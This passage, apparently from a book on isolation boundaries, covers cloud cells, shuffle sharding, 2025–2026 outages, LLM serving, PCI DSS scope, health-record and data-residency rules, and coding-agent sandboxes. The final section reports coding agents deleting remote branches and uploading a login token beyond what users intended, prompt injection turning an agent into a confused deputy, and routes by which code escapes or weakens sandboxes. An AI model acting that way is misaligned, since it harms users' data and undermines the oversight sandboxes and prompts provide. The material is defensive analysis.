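Redesign can also cost more than the crossings it would speed up. The hypothetical company with 1,000 servers spends $40,000 a year on crossings that take 2 microseconds each. If a new mechanism cut the time per crossing to 0.1 microseconds, the company would save $38,000 a year. If the redesign took one engineer a year and cost $200,000, the company would need more than five years to recover the money, even with no extra maintenance.

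A company with 100,000 such servers would save $3.8 million a year and recover the same $200,000 in under three weeks. This helps explain why large cloud providers experiment with mechanisms that ordinary developers ignore. Apple has a different advantage. It designs the iPhone's processor, kernel and memory allocators, so it can change them together without asking the owner to do anything.

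## Cells and separately scaled tiers in large cloud services

If a company installs the same faulty update on all its servers, the service can fail for everybody even though every process boundary and virtual machine works correctly. Faster memory protection doesn't prevent this. To limit such damage, operators of large cloud services often run several complete copies of a service, each with its own customers. They also divide services for an unrelated reason, to save money by adding capacity only to the busy parts.

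### How cells work

A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that serves some of the customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. A router reads an identifier in each request, such as the customer's ID, and forwards the request to the right cell. With ten equal cells, a fault that stays inside one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

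Cells limit the damage from two kinds of fault that spare servers can't fix. A bad update breaks the spares too, so operators install each update in one cell first. A "poison pill" request crashes any server that handles it, and when the client retries, the request crashes another server. With cells, the request can reach only the servers in its sender's cell.

Cells don't automatically improve average availability. A service with ten cells may have ten times as many failures, each affecting a tenth of the customers. AWS expects availability to improve anyway, because engineers can test a cell to its breaking point and have fewer servers to examine when it fails. Some companies may also prefer ten small outages to one that affects every customer and makes the news.

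Cells make operations more complex, require special tools and raise infrastructure costs. AWS notes that a company with 30 servers can often divide them into cells without adding more, but small groups need more spare capacity. If the work needs 20 servers and every group must be able to lose one, a single pool needs 21 servers. Splitting the work evenly among ten cells takes three servers per cell, or 30 in total.

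The router serves every cell, so its failure can affect all of them. AWS recommends keeping it as simple as possible and warns that calls between cells can quickly eliminate the benefit of separating them, since a cell that needs data from another may fail with it. Cells also share the control plane, the software that creates cells and moves customers between them. Existing cells should be able to keep working without it.

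### Shuffle sharding

Suppose a service has eight servers in four fixed pairs, and each customer uses one pair. If one customer sends requests that crash both servers in its pair, a quarter of the customers lose service. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how to reduce that share without adding servers, by assigning each customer a random pair so that pairs overlap.

```
all possible pairs                     8 × 7 / 2 = 28
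pairs that avoid both failed servers   6 × 5 / 2 = 15
pairs with at least one failed server  28 − 15   = 13
pairs with both failed servers                      1
```

If the operator spreads many customers evenly over the 28 pairs, the damage compares like this:

| Arrangement | Customers who lose both servers | Customers who lose one | Customers who lose neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four fixed pairs | 7 in 28 | None | 21 in 28 |
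| Random pairs | 1 in 28 | 12 in 28 | 15 in 28 |

AWS describes the result as seven times better, but two of the eight servers are down in both arrangements, and with random pairs nearly half the customers notice a problem. These customers keep their service only if their programs retry on the other server and that server has room. If customers are equally active and normally divide their requests between two servers, each of the six remaining servers gets 29% more work and may also fail if it lacks the spare capacity.

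The odds improve quickly with more servers. AWS invented the method for Route 53, its DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. Attackers often flood such services with false requests, and protecting every customer with special equipment would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Route 53 instead has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. This gives about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. An attack on one domain then leaves every other domain at least two working servers.

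Other software offers shuffle sharding but doesn't use it by default. The default shard size in Mimir, Grafana's database for monitoring data, is 0, so every customer uses all the servers. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding*, the documentation of a similar database, explains that its default balances the load well but lets one misbehaving customer affect all the others. This default is reasonable if the customers are departments of one company, but a business with paying clients has to know about the setting and choose a suitable shard size.

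### What crossed the boundaries in 2025

Google Cloud, AWS and Cloudflare had all divided their services across many locations before 2025. Google and AWS group their data centers into regions and divide each region into zones with separate facilities. All three companies still had large outages in 2025, and in each outage the fault spread through something the separate parts shared.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report on the June 2025 Google Cloud incident. A program called Service Control checks whether incoming requests are authorized and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own copy with its own database. In May, Google added a new quota check and installed it region by region, as its procedures required. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so the gradual installation did not test it.

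On June 12 somebody entered such a policy with blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so the databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blank fields and crashed everywhere. Engineers turned off the faulty check within 40 minutes, but one of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because all its copies restarted at once and overloaded their database.

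Google promised to distribute global data gradually, with time to detect errors, and to switch on new features region by region. It also promised to let requests through if a check in Service Control malfunctions. That is sensible for quotas, because the worst result is usually that a customer gets some free computing. But a check on who may read a file should refuse access if it malfunctions, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, so Google has to treat the two kinds of check differently.

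**AWS, October 2025.** This outage began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program plans which servers DynamoDB's internet name should lead to, and three others apply the plans. The three run in separate zones so that the loss of one zone can't stop them. However, they all write to the same DNS records for the region. On the night of October 19, two of them interfered with each other:

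1. The first confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile, the second applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first replaced the newer plan with its own. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second deleted the first one's plan because it was old, although it was now in use.

This left DynamoDB's main name in northern Virginia without any addresses, and the automation couldn't repair it. Engineers restored the records in under three hours, but the systems that start new virtual machines had fallen so far behind that the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

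The boundary between regions mostly contained the failure. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, and virtual machines that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy. But some customers couldn't log in to AWS's management console outside Virginia. Customers of the data warehouse Redshift in every region also couldn't run queries with one type of login, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia.

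AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the error and add safeguards. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. Its list of changes doesn't include dividing the region's DNS plan into smaller ones. AWS uses a single plan because doing so greatly simplifies managing capacity, so in this case it kept the shared component and repaired it.

Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, had an outage in November 2025. A file that helps its software recognize bots doubled in size and went to every machine in its network (Cloudflare, 2025). The software had room for 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so, but the new file exceeded that limit and the program that handles customers' traffic failed. Most traffic recovered about three hours after the first errors.

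The file had grown because a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. Engineers were making that change partly to improve isolation inside the database, so that one user's bad query couldn't affect other users, but it caused a failure across the whole network.

A similar dependency affected Google's language models in February 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that all Gemini models use. For about two hours, customers in the US and users of the global service received more errors whichever Gemini model they chose.

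### Cloudflare's "fail small" program

Cloudflare had a second global outage on December 5, 2025, which affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had been trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that both outages followed configuration changes that reached the whole network within seconds. These changes skipped the stages used for new software, which went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and was stopped automatically if a check failed.

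This speed mattered because attackers change their methods quickly, and a defense that takes an hour to reach the last customer leaves that customer exposed for an hour. But Cloudflare concluded that changes are rarely that urgent. It made staged configuration changes the most important part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a program that took priority over other work.

The program itself caused an outage before it was finished. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers wanted to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new task asked a database for addresses awaiting deletion, but left a value blank. The database returned every customer-owned block of addresses, and the task began deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped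 it. Engineers restored the last blocks about five hours after the deletions began.

The task withdrew the blocks gradually, so about three-quarters were unaffected. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. This is evidence that slow changes limit damage, but the automatic checks Cloudflare had promised weren't yet in place for this system.

In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the program was complete. A tool called Snapstone now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them if errors increase. Programs that receive an unreadable file keep using the old one. If there is no old file, they either let traffic through or block it, depending on the product. Engineers also have emergency access to 18 important services, because Cloudflare's own security systems delayed repairs in the earlier outages.

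Cloudflare has also begun dividing its services into something like cells. Its Workers system runs as several independent services, one of them only for customers on the free plan. New versions go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. Mistakes therefore affect free customers first, and paying customers get a more thoroughly tested service.

It is too early to tell whether Cloudflare will keep its staged releases when a team is in a hurry. Urgency is the main pressure to skip stages, since waiting between them uses very little processor time. To discourage exceptions, Cloudflare uses AI tools to check all new code against mandatory engineering rules.

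### When a failure overloads the other copies

A fault can also spread between parts that share no files or databases, if customers of the failed part all move to the others. On October 20, 2026, a damaged underground cable cut power to one of Google's three London zones. The backup generators didn't start, because their controller detected voltage on a second supply line that technicians had disconnected for repairs. Batteries kept the zone running for only a few minutes.

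The other two zones still had power. Google Cloud reports that customers' programs and databases moved to them automatically and used up much of the free capacity there. Some regional control systems also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for responses. Customers who had never used the failed zone therefore saw errors and delays. The main disruption lasted a little over six hours.

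AWS says that cells weren't designed to take over one another's work. This prevents a failed cell from passing its load to the rest, but its customers have to wait for repairs unless the operator pays for a replica elsewhere. A service can promise to move all of them only if it keeps enough spare capacity, which earns nothing most of the time.

### Scaling parts separately

Developers told Ghemawat and colleagues that independent scaling was among their main reasons for splitting programs. To scale parts of a service independently, engineers divide it by function instead of by customer, into groups of servers called tiers. Scaling each tier separately often saves less than it appears to.

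Suppose a program has two functions, A and B, and each keeps two processor cores busy at current traffic. Every copy of A needs 0.5 GB of memory, and every copy of B needs 20 GB because it holds a large table. A merged copy, which runs both functions, needs 20.5 GB however many cores it uses. If each copy can use only one core, the company needs either four merged copies or two copies of A and two of B.

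| Cores available to each copy | Memory if merged | Memory if split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 × 20.5 = 82 GB | 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 20 = 41 GB |
| 2 | 2 × 20.5 = 41 GB | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 GB |
| 4 | 20.5 GB | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 GB |

Splitting halves the memory when each copy uses one core, but this saving, the best reason for the split, may disappear when the company buys new servers. If a single copy uses four cores, merging needs no more memory than splitting and avoids sending messages between A and B. The company could get the same improvement by rewriting the program to use several cores, or by letting all copies on a machine share one table.

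The case for splitting is stronger when one function is much busier than the other. Suppose A needs 100 cores and B needs 4, and each copy can use four cores. The company needs 26 merged copies, using 533 GB of memory in total. If it separates the tiers, it needs 25 copies of A and one of B, using 32.5 GB. A single server with 104 cores could still run everything in one 20.5 GB copy, but the whole service would stop if that server failed.

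Engineers reverse such splits when they cost too much. In 2023 a team at Amazon's Prime Video reported that it had cut the infrastructure cost of a service for detecting faults in video streams by more than 90%. The original version's separately scaled parts passed video frames through online storage. The team moved the parts into one process, where frames stayed in memory, and ran several copies of that process when one wasn't enough. The old boundary didn't protect users, so the team had to consider only cost and performance.

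### Splitting language-model serving

Running large language models provides a better case for separate tiers. A model answers a request in two phases. The first, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of calculation. The second, called decode, writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each decode step requires less calculation, but the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory again, so memory speed is usually the limit. If the same processors do both, one user's long prompt can interrupt the answers other users are waiting for.

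An operator can instead run prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machine then has to send its intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, to the decode machine. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the size is:

```
2 (keys and values) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes
= 327,680 bytes per token
```

A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore produces about 3.3 GB. A fast data-center link of 400 gigabits per second carries this in 0.07 seconds, while an ordinary 10-gigabit link needs 2.6 seconds. The transfer happens only once per request, so an operator with fast links can easily accept the 0.07-second delay if the answer takes several seconds to write.

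The reported gains from separating prompt processing from token generation depend on what the operator wants to improve. The 2024 DistServe paper reported that separation handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems, counting only requests that met limits on delay. That measure favors a design that prevents interruptions. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, recommends separation for controlling the delay before an answer starts and the delays between tokens, but warns that it doesn't increase total throughput.

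NVIDIA researchers compared many configurations in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) and found that separating prefill from decode worked best for large models and for traffic with long prompts relative to the answers. They also stressed that operators must keep adjusting how they divide processors between the two. Suppose an operator divides eight processors equally, but customers start submitting long documents and asking for short summaries, so the ideal split becomes six for prefill and two for decode. The four prefill processors can handle only two-thirds of the traffic that the ideal split could serve, and two-thirds of the decode capacity is idle.

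A large operator can move machines between the prefill and decode groups or choose very unequal sizes for them. In its December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a minimum of 32 processors for prefill and 320 for decode with its V3 model. A small operator has less room to adjust and may do better with chunked prefill, which divides long prompts into pieces and processes them between steps of other users' answers. This reduces interruptions without a second group of machines or a network transfer. The operator can test both arrangements on its own traffic before choosing.

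## Payment cards, health records and data residency

When software handles card numbers or medical records, people outside the company often have an interest in keeping it divided, and a law or an industry standard may make merging it expensive or illegal. Prime Video's engineers were free to merge their service because nobody outside the company had such an interest.

### What a card number brings into scope

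The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) encourages merchants to split software mainly because isolating the systems that handle card data reduces how much must be audited. The standard is a contractual requirement, not a law. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard impose it on merchants, usually through the merchants' banks. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, writes the standard.

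WithPCI's *Scope of PCI DSS Requirements*, an unofficial copy of the standard's chapter on scope, lists the systems that the requirements cover. They include every system that stores, processes or transmits card data, every system with an unrestricted connection to one of those, and anything else that could affect the data's security, such as the server that checks employees' passwords.

Segmentation means isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest of the company's network, for example with firewalls. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Network Segmentation* confirms that it is optional, but in a "flat" network, which has no such barriers, the whole network is in scope. To keep a computer out of scope, the company must isolate it so well that it couldn't affect the security of card data even if an attacker controlled it.

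Suppose an online shop has nine systems that handle or protect card data, and 50 other computers in its offices and warehouse. Without tokenization, a payment works like this:

1. The customer types a card number into the shop's own payment page, and the web server receives it.
2. The order system sends the number to a payment processor, which asks the customer's bank to approve the purchase.
3. A database stores the number for future purchases, and a backup server copies it.
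4. If the customer wants a refund, an employee looks up the number in the customer-service system.

Five systems handle the card number, and four others could affect its security: the firewall, the password server, the log server and the administrators' computer. These nine systems are in scope, and on a flat network the other 50 computers are too.

Tokenization replaces the card number with a substitute called a token. The shop embeds the processor's payment form in its own page, so the customer's browser sends the card number directly to the processor and the shop's database never holds it. The processor keeps the number and gives the shop a token, which the shop sends back to refund the customer or charge them again.

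A shop that encrypts card numbers but can decrypt them is still in scope for PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Tokens reduce that scope because only the processor can turn them back into card numbers.

GRC Solutions' *How to reduce your PCI DSS scope and CDE* counts 277 requirements in the full PCI DSS standard, arranged in 12 main groups. A shop that leaves all electronic handling of card data to approved companies may qualify for a much shorter questionnaire, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire A and Attestation of Compliance* (2025), which includes requirements from seven of the 12 groups. The questionnaire still covers the shop's web page that contains the processor's payment form, because that page affects how the card data travels.

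| Shop's design | Shop systems in scope | Requirements to consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payment form, flat network | 59 | All 277 |
| Own payment form, segmented network | 9 | All 277 |
| Processor's form in the shop's page, tokens in the database | 1, the web server | Questionnaire A |
| Website and payments both outsourced | 0 | Questionnaire A, without the parts on computer systems |

Shops with physical card terminals can get a similar reduction if the terminals encrypt each card number with a key the shop doesn't have. GRC Solutions counts 21 requirements for shops that use such terminals.

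In this example, segmentation removes 50 systems from the audit but doesn't reduce the number of requirements. Tokenization reduces both, so a shop gains more by getting rid of card numbers than by building a boundary around them. The processor then holds the card numbers of many shops and has to isolate them much more carefully. This is probably a good trade, because a large processor can spread the cost of its boundary over millions of payments, but a break-in there would affect far more people than one at a single shop.

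### Tests and compliance rates

A company that uses segmentation to reduce the scope of its audit must show that the segmentation works. The PCI Security Standards Council requires penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on the network, to cover the segmentation. Under the current version of the council's standard, 4.0.1, merchants must test the segmentation at least every 12 months and after any change to it. Companies that provide services to merchants must test it every six months.

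Like a certificate for a separation kernel, a segmentation test result covers only the system that the testers examined. Engineers may add and remove servers in a cloud network every day, so a year-old result may no longer describe the network. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) names maintaining effective segmentation as a key challenge in such networks.

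Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* suggests that many companies stop meeting some requirements between audits. It uses draft assessments from before each company's final annual one, and nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment. The share that still had every required control in place fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2023. The table shows the share of companies that fully met some of the requirements most relevant to segmentation.

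| Requirement | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict connections between card systems and untrusted networks | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| Keep an inventory of the systems in scope | 82.9% | 72.3% |
| Carry out penetration tests | 65.7% | 67.7% |

Most companies kept the barrier itself, but many fell behind on checking whether it was complete. A firewall does little to protect a card database that is on the wrong side of it and missing from the inventory.

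The overall decline was probably less severe than it looks. A company fails if it lacks a single control, and in 2023 the companies lacked only 4.5% of the controls on average. Verizon suggests that they spent much of their time that year preparing for a new version of the standard. The sample was also small. Its percentages fit a total of 63 companies, so 14.3% would be nine companies. The sample's makeup also changed over the years. Full compliance rose from 27.9% in 2019 to 43.4% in 2020, but Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) attributes this mostly to a larger share of data from Asia and the Pacific, where compliance was much higher.

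### A change for online shops in 2025

When shops stop storing card numbers, thieves have to steal them somewhere else. Verizon reports that attackers increasingly target scripts on payment pages to copy card numbers as customers type them. Many of these scripts come from other companies. A shop that embeds the processor's form in its own page is also at risk, because a malicious script on the page could replace the form with a fake one.

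The Council therefore added two requirements to the standard, with a deadline of 31 March 2025. Merchants would have to approve and keep track of the scripts on their payment pages, and detect unauthorized changes to those pages. Merchants complained that this was too complex. Two months before the deadline, the Council removed both requirements from Questionnaire A (Malone, 2025, *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*). To use the questionnaire, merchants must instead confirm that their site isn't vulnerable to attacks from scripts. Both requirements remain in the full standard.

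The new condition may be harder to meet than it looks. TrustedSec, which assesses merchants, complains in *The Hidden Trap in the PCI DSS SAQ A Changes* that the Council recommended the two deleted requirements as a way to meet the condition. According to usd's *PCI Council Released Update of SAQ A*, merchants who can't confirm that their site is safe have to use a longer form with over 100 more requirements. That gives a small shop a strong reason to say its site is safe, even if nobody there knows how to check a script.

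### Addiction treatment records

US rules known as 42 CFR Part 2 protect the records of patients in federally assisted programs that treat drug and alcohol problems. People may avoid treatment if they fear that an employer or a prosecutor could see their records. According to the Center for Health Care Strategies' *Changes to Substance Use Disorder Confidentiality Regulations*, the rules once required a program to get the patient's written consent for each disclosure. A doctor or hospital that received the records had to keep them apart from the patient's other records.

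In 2020 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to bring these rules closer to HIPAA, the general US law on medical privacy. HHS announced the final rule in February 2024 and summarizes it in *Fact Sheet 42 CFR Part 2 Final Rule*. A patient can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Most recipients can then pass the records on under the ordinary HIPAA rules. After public comments, HHS also added an express statement that nobody has to segregate the records.

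The rules still bar anyone from using the records to investigate or prosecute the patient without the patient's consent or a court order. A hospital may mix the records with its other files, but if the police ask for a patient's file, someone has to work out which pages came from the treatment program. Healio's *What providers should know about changes to substance use confidentiality regulations* (2024) says hospitals may continue to separate or track the records. It also predicts more consistent enforcement, because HIPAA's penalties replaced criminal ones that the authorities had rarely used.

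The new rule also gives extra protection to a counselor's notes analyzing what a patient said in a session, but only if the counselor chooses to keep them apart from the rest of the record. The general consent doesn't cover these separate notes, so anyone who wants them needs a specific consent.

Doctors and hospitals bore the daily inconvenience of the old separation. The Center for Health Care Strategies reports that they struggled to apply the rules and worried that the record-keeping would discourage screening for addiction. Patients are also worse off if a doctor can't see their full history. But when the records leak, the people who may lose a job or face arrest are mostly patients.

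### Tagging sensitive health data

Hospitals could in principle combine the files and still protect the sensitive parts. Data Segmentation for Privacy, a standard from the health-data organization HL7, lets a sender label a whole document, a section or a single entry. The sender might label a prescription as restricted and not to be passed on without consent. The recipient's software must then check who is asking for the record and whether to display the entry, because the label itself doesn't block access.

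Adoption stayed low partly because a hospital gains little by labeling records if the receiving clinics' software can't act on the labels, and clinics won't benefit much from buying software that can until someone sends them labeled records. The federal program that certifies health-record software made support for the labels optional, so vendors had little reason to be the first to add it.

Deciding what to label is also difficult. Suppose a hospital hides a patient's diagnosis of opioid addiction but leaves visible a prescription for naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. A pharmacist could easily guess the diagnosis. If the hospital hides the prescription too, a surgeon may give the patient an opioid painkiller and not know why it isn't working. Doctors' notes may mention the addiction in any paragraph, and software that searches for such passages will miss some.

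The hospital pays for the software and the labeling, and a doctor may be held responsible for a treatment that goes wrong because information was missing. Most of the privacy benefit goes to the patient, so hospitals and doctors have a weak incentive to use a boundary when it is voluntary.

### What data-residency laws demand

Data residency means keeping data in a particular country or region. Governments want it for several reasons, including privacy, access for their own police, and fear that a foreign government could read the data or cut off the service.

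| Law | Main demand |
| --- | --- |
| EU data protection regulation (in force since 2018) | Personal data may leave only if it will have adequate protection, for example under an approved contract |
| Russia's localization law (2015) | Companies must store Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia |
| China's cybersecurity and personal information laws (2017 and 2021) | Operators of critical infrastructure and companies with data on very many people must store it in China, and generally need a security review to export it |
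| India's central bank rule on payments (2018) | Payment companies must store payment data only in India |

The EU doesn't generally require companies to store data in the EU, although many find it simpler than justifying each transfer. India's rule is much stricter. In 2021 its central bank barred Mastercard from adding new customers until the company complied, and it lifted the ban about a year later.

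Some rules on sending or storing personal data abroad became stricter in 2025. In April, the US began restricting transfers of large amounts of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. In July, Russia barred companies from using foreign databases even for the initial collection of its citizens' data. In September, however, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the agreement under which European companies send personal data to certified US companies.

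Customers can satisfy most residency rules by choosing a cloud provider's region in the right country, but they lose some of the savings from sharing servers across regions. Suppose a company's European and American users each need 100 servers at their busiest time and only 40 when the other group is busiest. A shared pool of about 140 servers could handle both. If the law requires separate pools, the company needs 200, or 43% more.

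### Sovereign clouds

A company in one country can control data stored in another. Under a 2018 law called the CLOUD Act, US authorities can order a US provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked an executive of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee under oath that French public data would never be handed over this way without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

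A sovereign cloud is meant to keep control, as well as data, in one jurisdiction. Google, for example, licenses its technology to S3NS, a French company that the defense contractor Thales controls. Amazon chose to run its own. Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026) describes the service, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026:

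- Its data centers are physically and logically separate from AWS's other regions, and it has its own systems for logins, billing and measuring usage.
- Only EU residents operate it. In an emergency, authorized staff can use a copy of the source code to maintain the services.
- It can keep running indefinitely if communications with the rest of the world fail.
- A German parent company and three subsidiaries manage it, under directors who are EU citizens.

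Amazon says this gives customers legal as well as technical protection. But Amazon still owns the business, and CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* reports that many buyers ask whether a provider headquartered outside Europe can offer credible sovereignty. No court has yet had to decide whether a US order to Amazon would reach the German company's data. S3NS has a stronger claim to legal independence, although it depends on Google for its software.

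Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German part of its European sovereign cloud. According to TelecomTV's *AWS activates sovereign cloud in Europe*, the investment runs until 2040, an average of about €490 million a year from 2024. Only part of this pays for the separation, because any new region needs buildings and servers. The separation adds a second set of operators, managers and internal systems. Customers also get fewer services, a little over 90 at launch.

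AWS says that most of its customers can meet their requirements in its six ordinary EU regions. The sovereign cloud is for governments and regulated companies that want more than those regions offer. They may want it for reasons that residency laws don't cover, such as the risk that the US government orders US companies to stop serving them during a political dispute.

Customers may also get some fault containment. Because the sovereign cloud has its own login system and no critical dependencies outside the EU, an outage like the one in Virginia in October 2025 shouldn't affect its logins. But it offers many of the same services as the provider's regular cloud, so a bug in their shared code could still affect both.

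### What happens when the rule changes

For a boundary that reduces an audit, the rule for keeping it needs another term:

```
keep the boundary if   C < p × (L_merged − L_split) + A
```

Here A is the yearly saving on audits and compliance work. At the lower risk in the earlier example, the company removed a $40,000 boundary because it was worth only $27,000 a year. If the boundary also saves $25,000 a year in audit work, it is worth $52,000 a year and the company keeps it.

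This supports the view that regulation makes boundaries last. Unlike p, A can be estimated from invoices and doesn't seem smaller after a few quiet years. Certification savings protect partitions in aircraft in the same way. Verizon's figures also fit this view, since more than 90% of companies kept card systems apart from untrusted networks even while neglecting other requirements.

Critics of compliance argue that companies draw such boundaries to satisfy auditors, and that the boundaries move when the rule does. The formula also supports this view. If the Council changed the standard so that the $25,000 saving disappeared, the boundary would again cost the company $13,000 a year more than it was worth, although the danger to card numbers would be the same. Small changes in wording can matter. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* notes that many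 requirements now cover anything that could affect the security of card data, where they used to cover anything that could affect the environment that holds the data. Some systems may therefore be covered for the first time without any change to the network.

These boundaries can still be useful, even though the critics are right about where companies draw them. A shop that adopts tokens only to shorten a compliance form still has no card numbers in its database for thieves to steal. The protection is weakest where auditors and attackers look for different things, as with the scripts on payment pages.

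How long a rule lasts depends a good deal on who can change it. Banks and card companies lose money when thieves use stolen card numbers, and they impose the card standard on merchants, who pay for most of the protection. They have made concessions to small shops but have kept the basic definition of scope for years. Patients had much less influence over Part 2. They could send comments to HHS, as hospitals, insurers and software vendors did, and the final version dropped the separation requirement.

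Hospitals had until February 2026 to comply with the new rule, so it is too early to tell how many will merge the records. Some may keep separate systems for years only because merging them would also cost money.

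## Sandboxes in AI coding agents and how users opt out

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, test and repair software. Cloud providers' virtual machines can protect other customers from whatever an agent runs, but many developers run agents on their own laptops, which also hold their passwords and private files. These developers can often turn off the protections there with a single setting.

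Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. A program on the developer's laptop sends the request to the model, which usually runs on the AI company's servers, and the model returns an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action and sends back the result. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model signals that the job is finished. Many of the actions are shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the developer can.

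Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes incidents at the company. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In both cases the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An agent that follows them becomes a confused deputy, acting for the attacker with all the developer's permissions.

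### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Coding agents have two main layers of protection on a user's machine. Permission prompts pause the agent before an action so the user can approve it, which makes them dependent on the user's judgment. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a command can do while it runs, even if the user has approved it.

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It has no direct network connection, and a small program outside the sandbox checks each destination against a list. Any process the command starts has the same limits.

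Suppose the agent installs a library that contains a malicious script. The script can read the developer's login keys, because the default rules let sandboxed commands read most of the computer, but the network limits stop it from sending them to the attacker. Without limits on writing files, the script could change a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and the attacker's code would then run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore argues that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network.

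Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. Local tool servers, which connect the agent to things like databases, run with the user's full access.

An agent can also do harm without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) describes how Codex, the company's agent, could put malicious code into a project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter. If the developer's editor runs that copy whenever a file is saved, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox at the next save.

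### Codex starts sandboxed and Claude Code doesn't

Codex applies its sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox as an option in October 2025, and a year later it was still off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox at the start | On | Off |
| Systems it supports | macOS, Linux, Windows | macOS, Linux, and Windows through a Linux subsystem |
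| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder, apart from some settings | The project folder and a temporary folder, apart from some settings |
| Network access in the sandbox | Blocked | New destinations need approval |
| Setting that stops the prompts | Full Access, which also removes the sandbox | Bypass mode, which leaves the sandbox on if the user has turned it on |

A Codex user who chooses Full Access to get rid of prompts also gives up the sandbox. Another preset keeps the sandbox and asks for approval only when a command needs to go beyond it.

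Claude Code's bypass mode leaves a sandbox in place but weakens it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside. Normally the user has to approve the retry, but in bypass mode it needs no approval. Bypass mode also lets sandboxed commands connect to destinations that aren't on the allowed list. One setting prevents the retries and another restores the limit on destinations, but users have to know about both.

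Even when a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required package is missing. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older version of the documentation, mentions a warning when this happens. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, Claude Code would refuse to run instead, and an administrator can require that.

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex and Claude Code all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026. But a sandbox that is off by default, as Java's Security Manager was, protects only the people who turn it on.

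### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different boundary for each of the company's main products.

The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in containers that use gVisor. Each session has its own files, which disappear when the session ends. Since the code never runs on the user's computer, the containers mainly protect Anthropic and its other customers. Claude can't reach the files on the user's computer, which keeps them safe but also prevents Claude from working on them directly.

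Claude Code has to work with the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine with permission prompts and an optional sandbox. Anthropic considered prompts workable for Claude Code because developers can usually understand the commands they are asked to approve.

Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users may have no idea what a command like this does:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
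```

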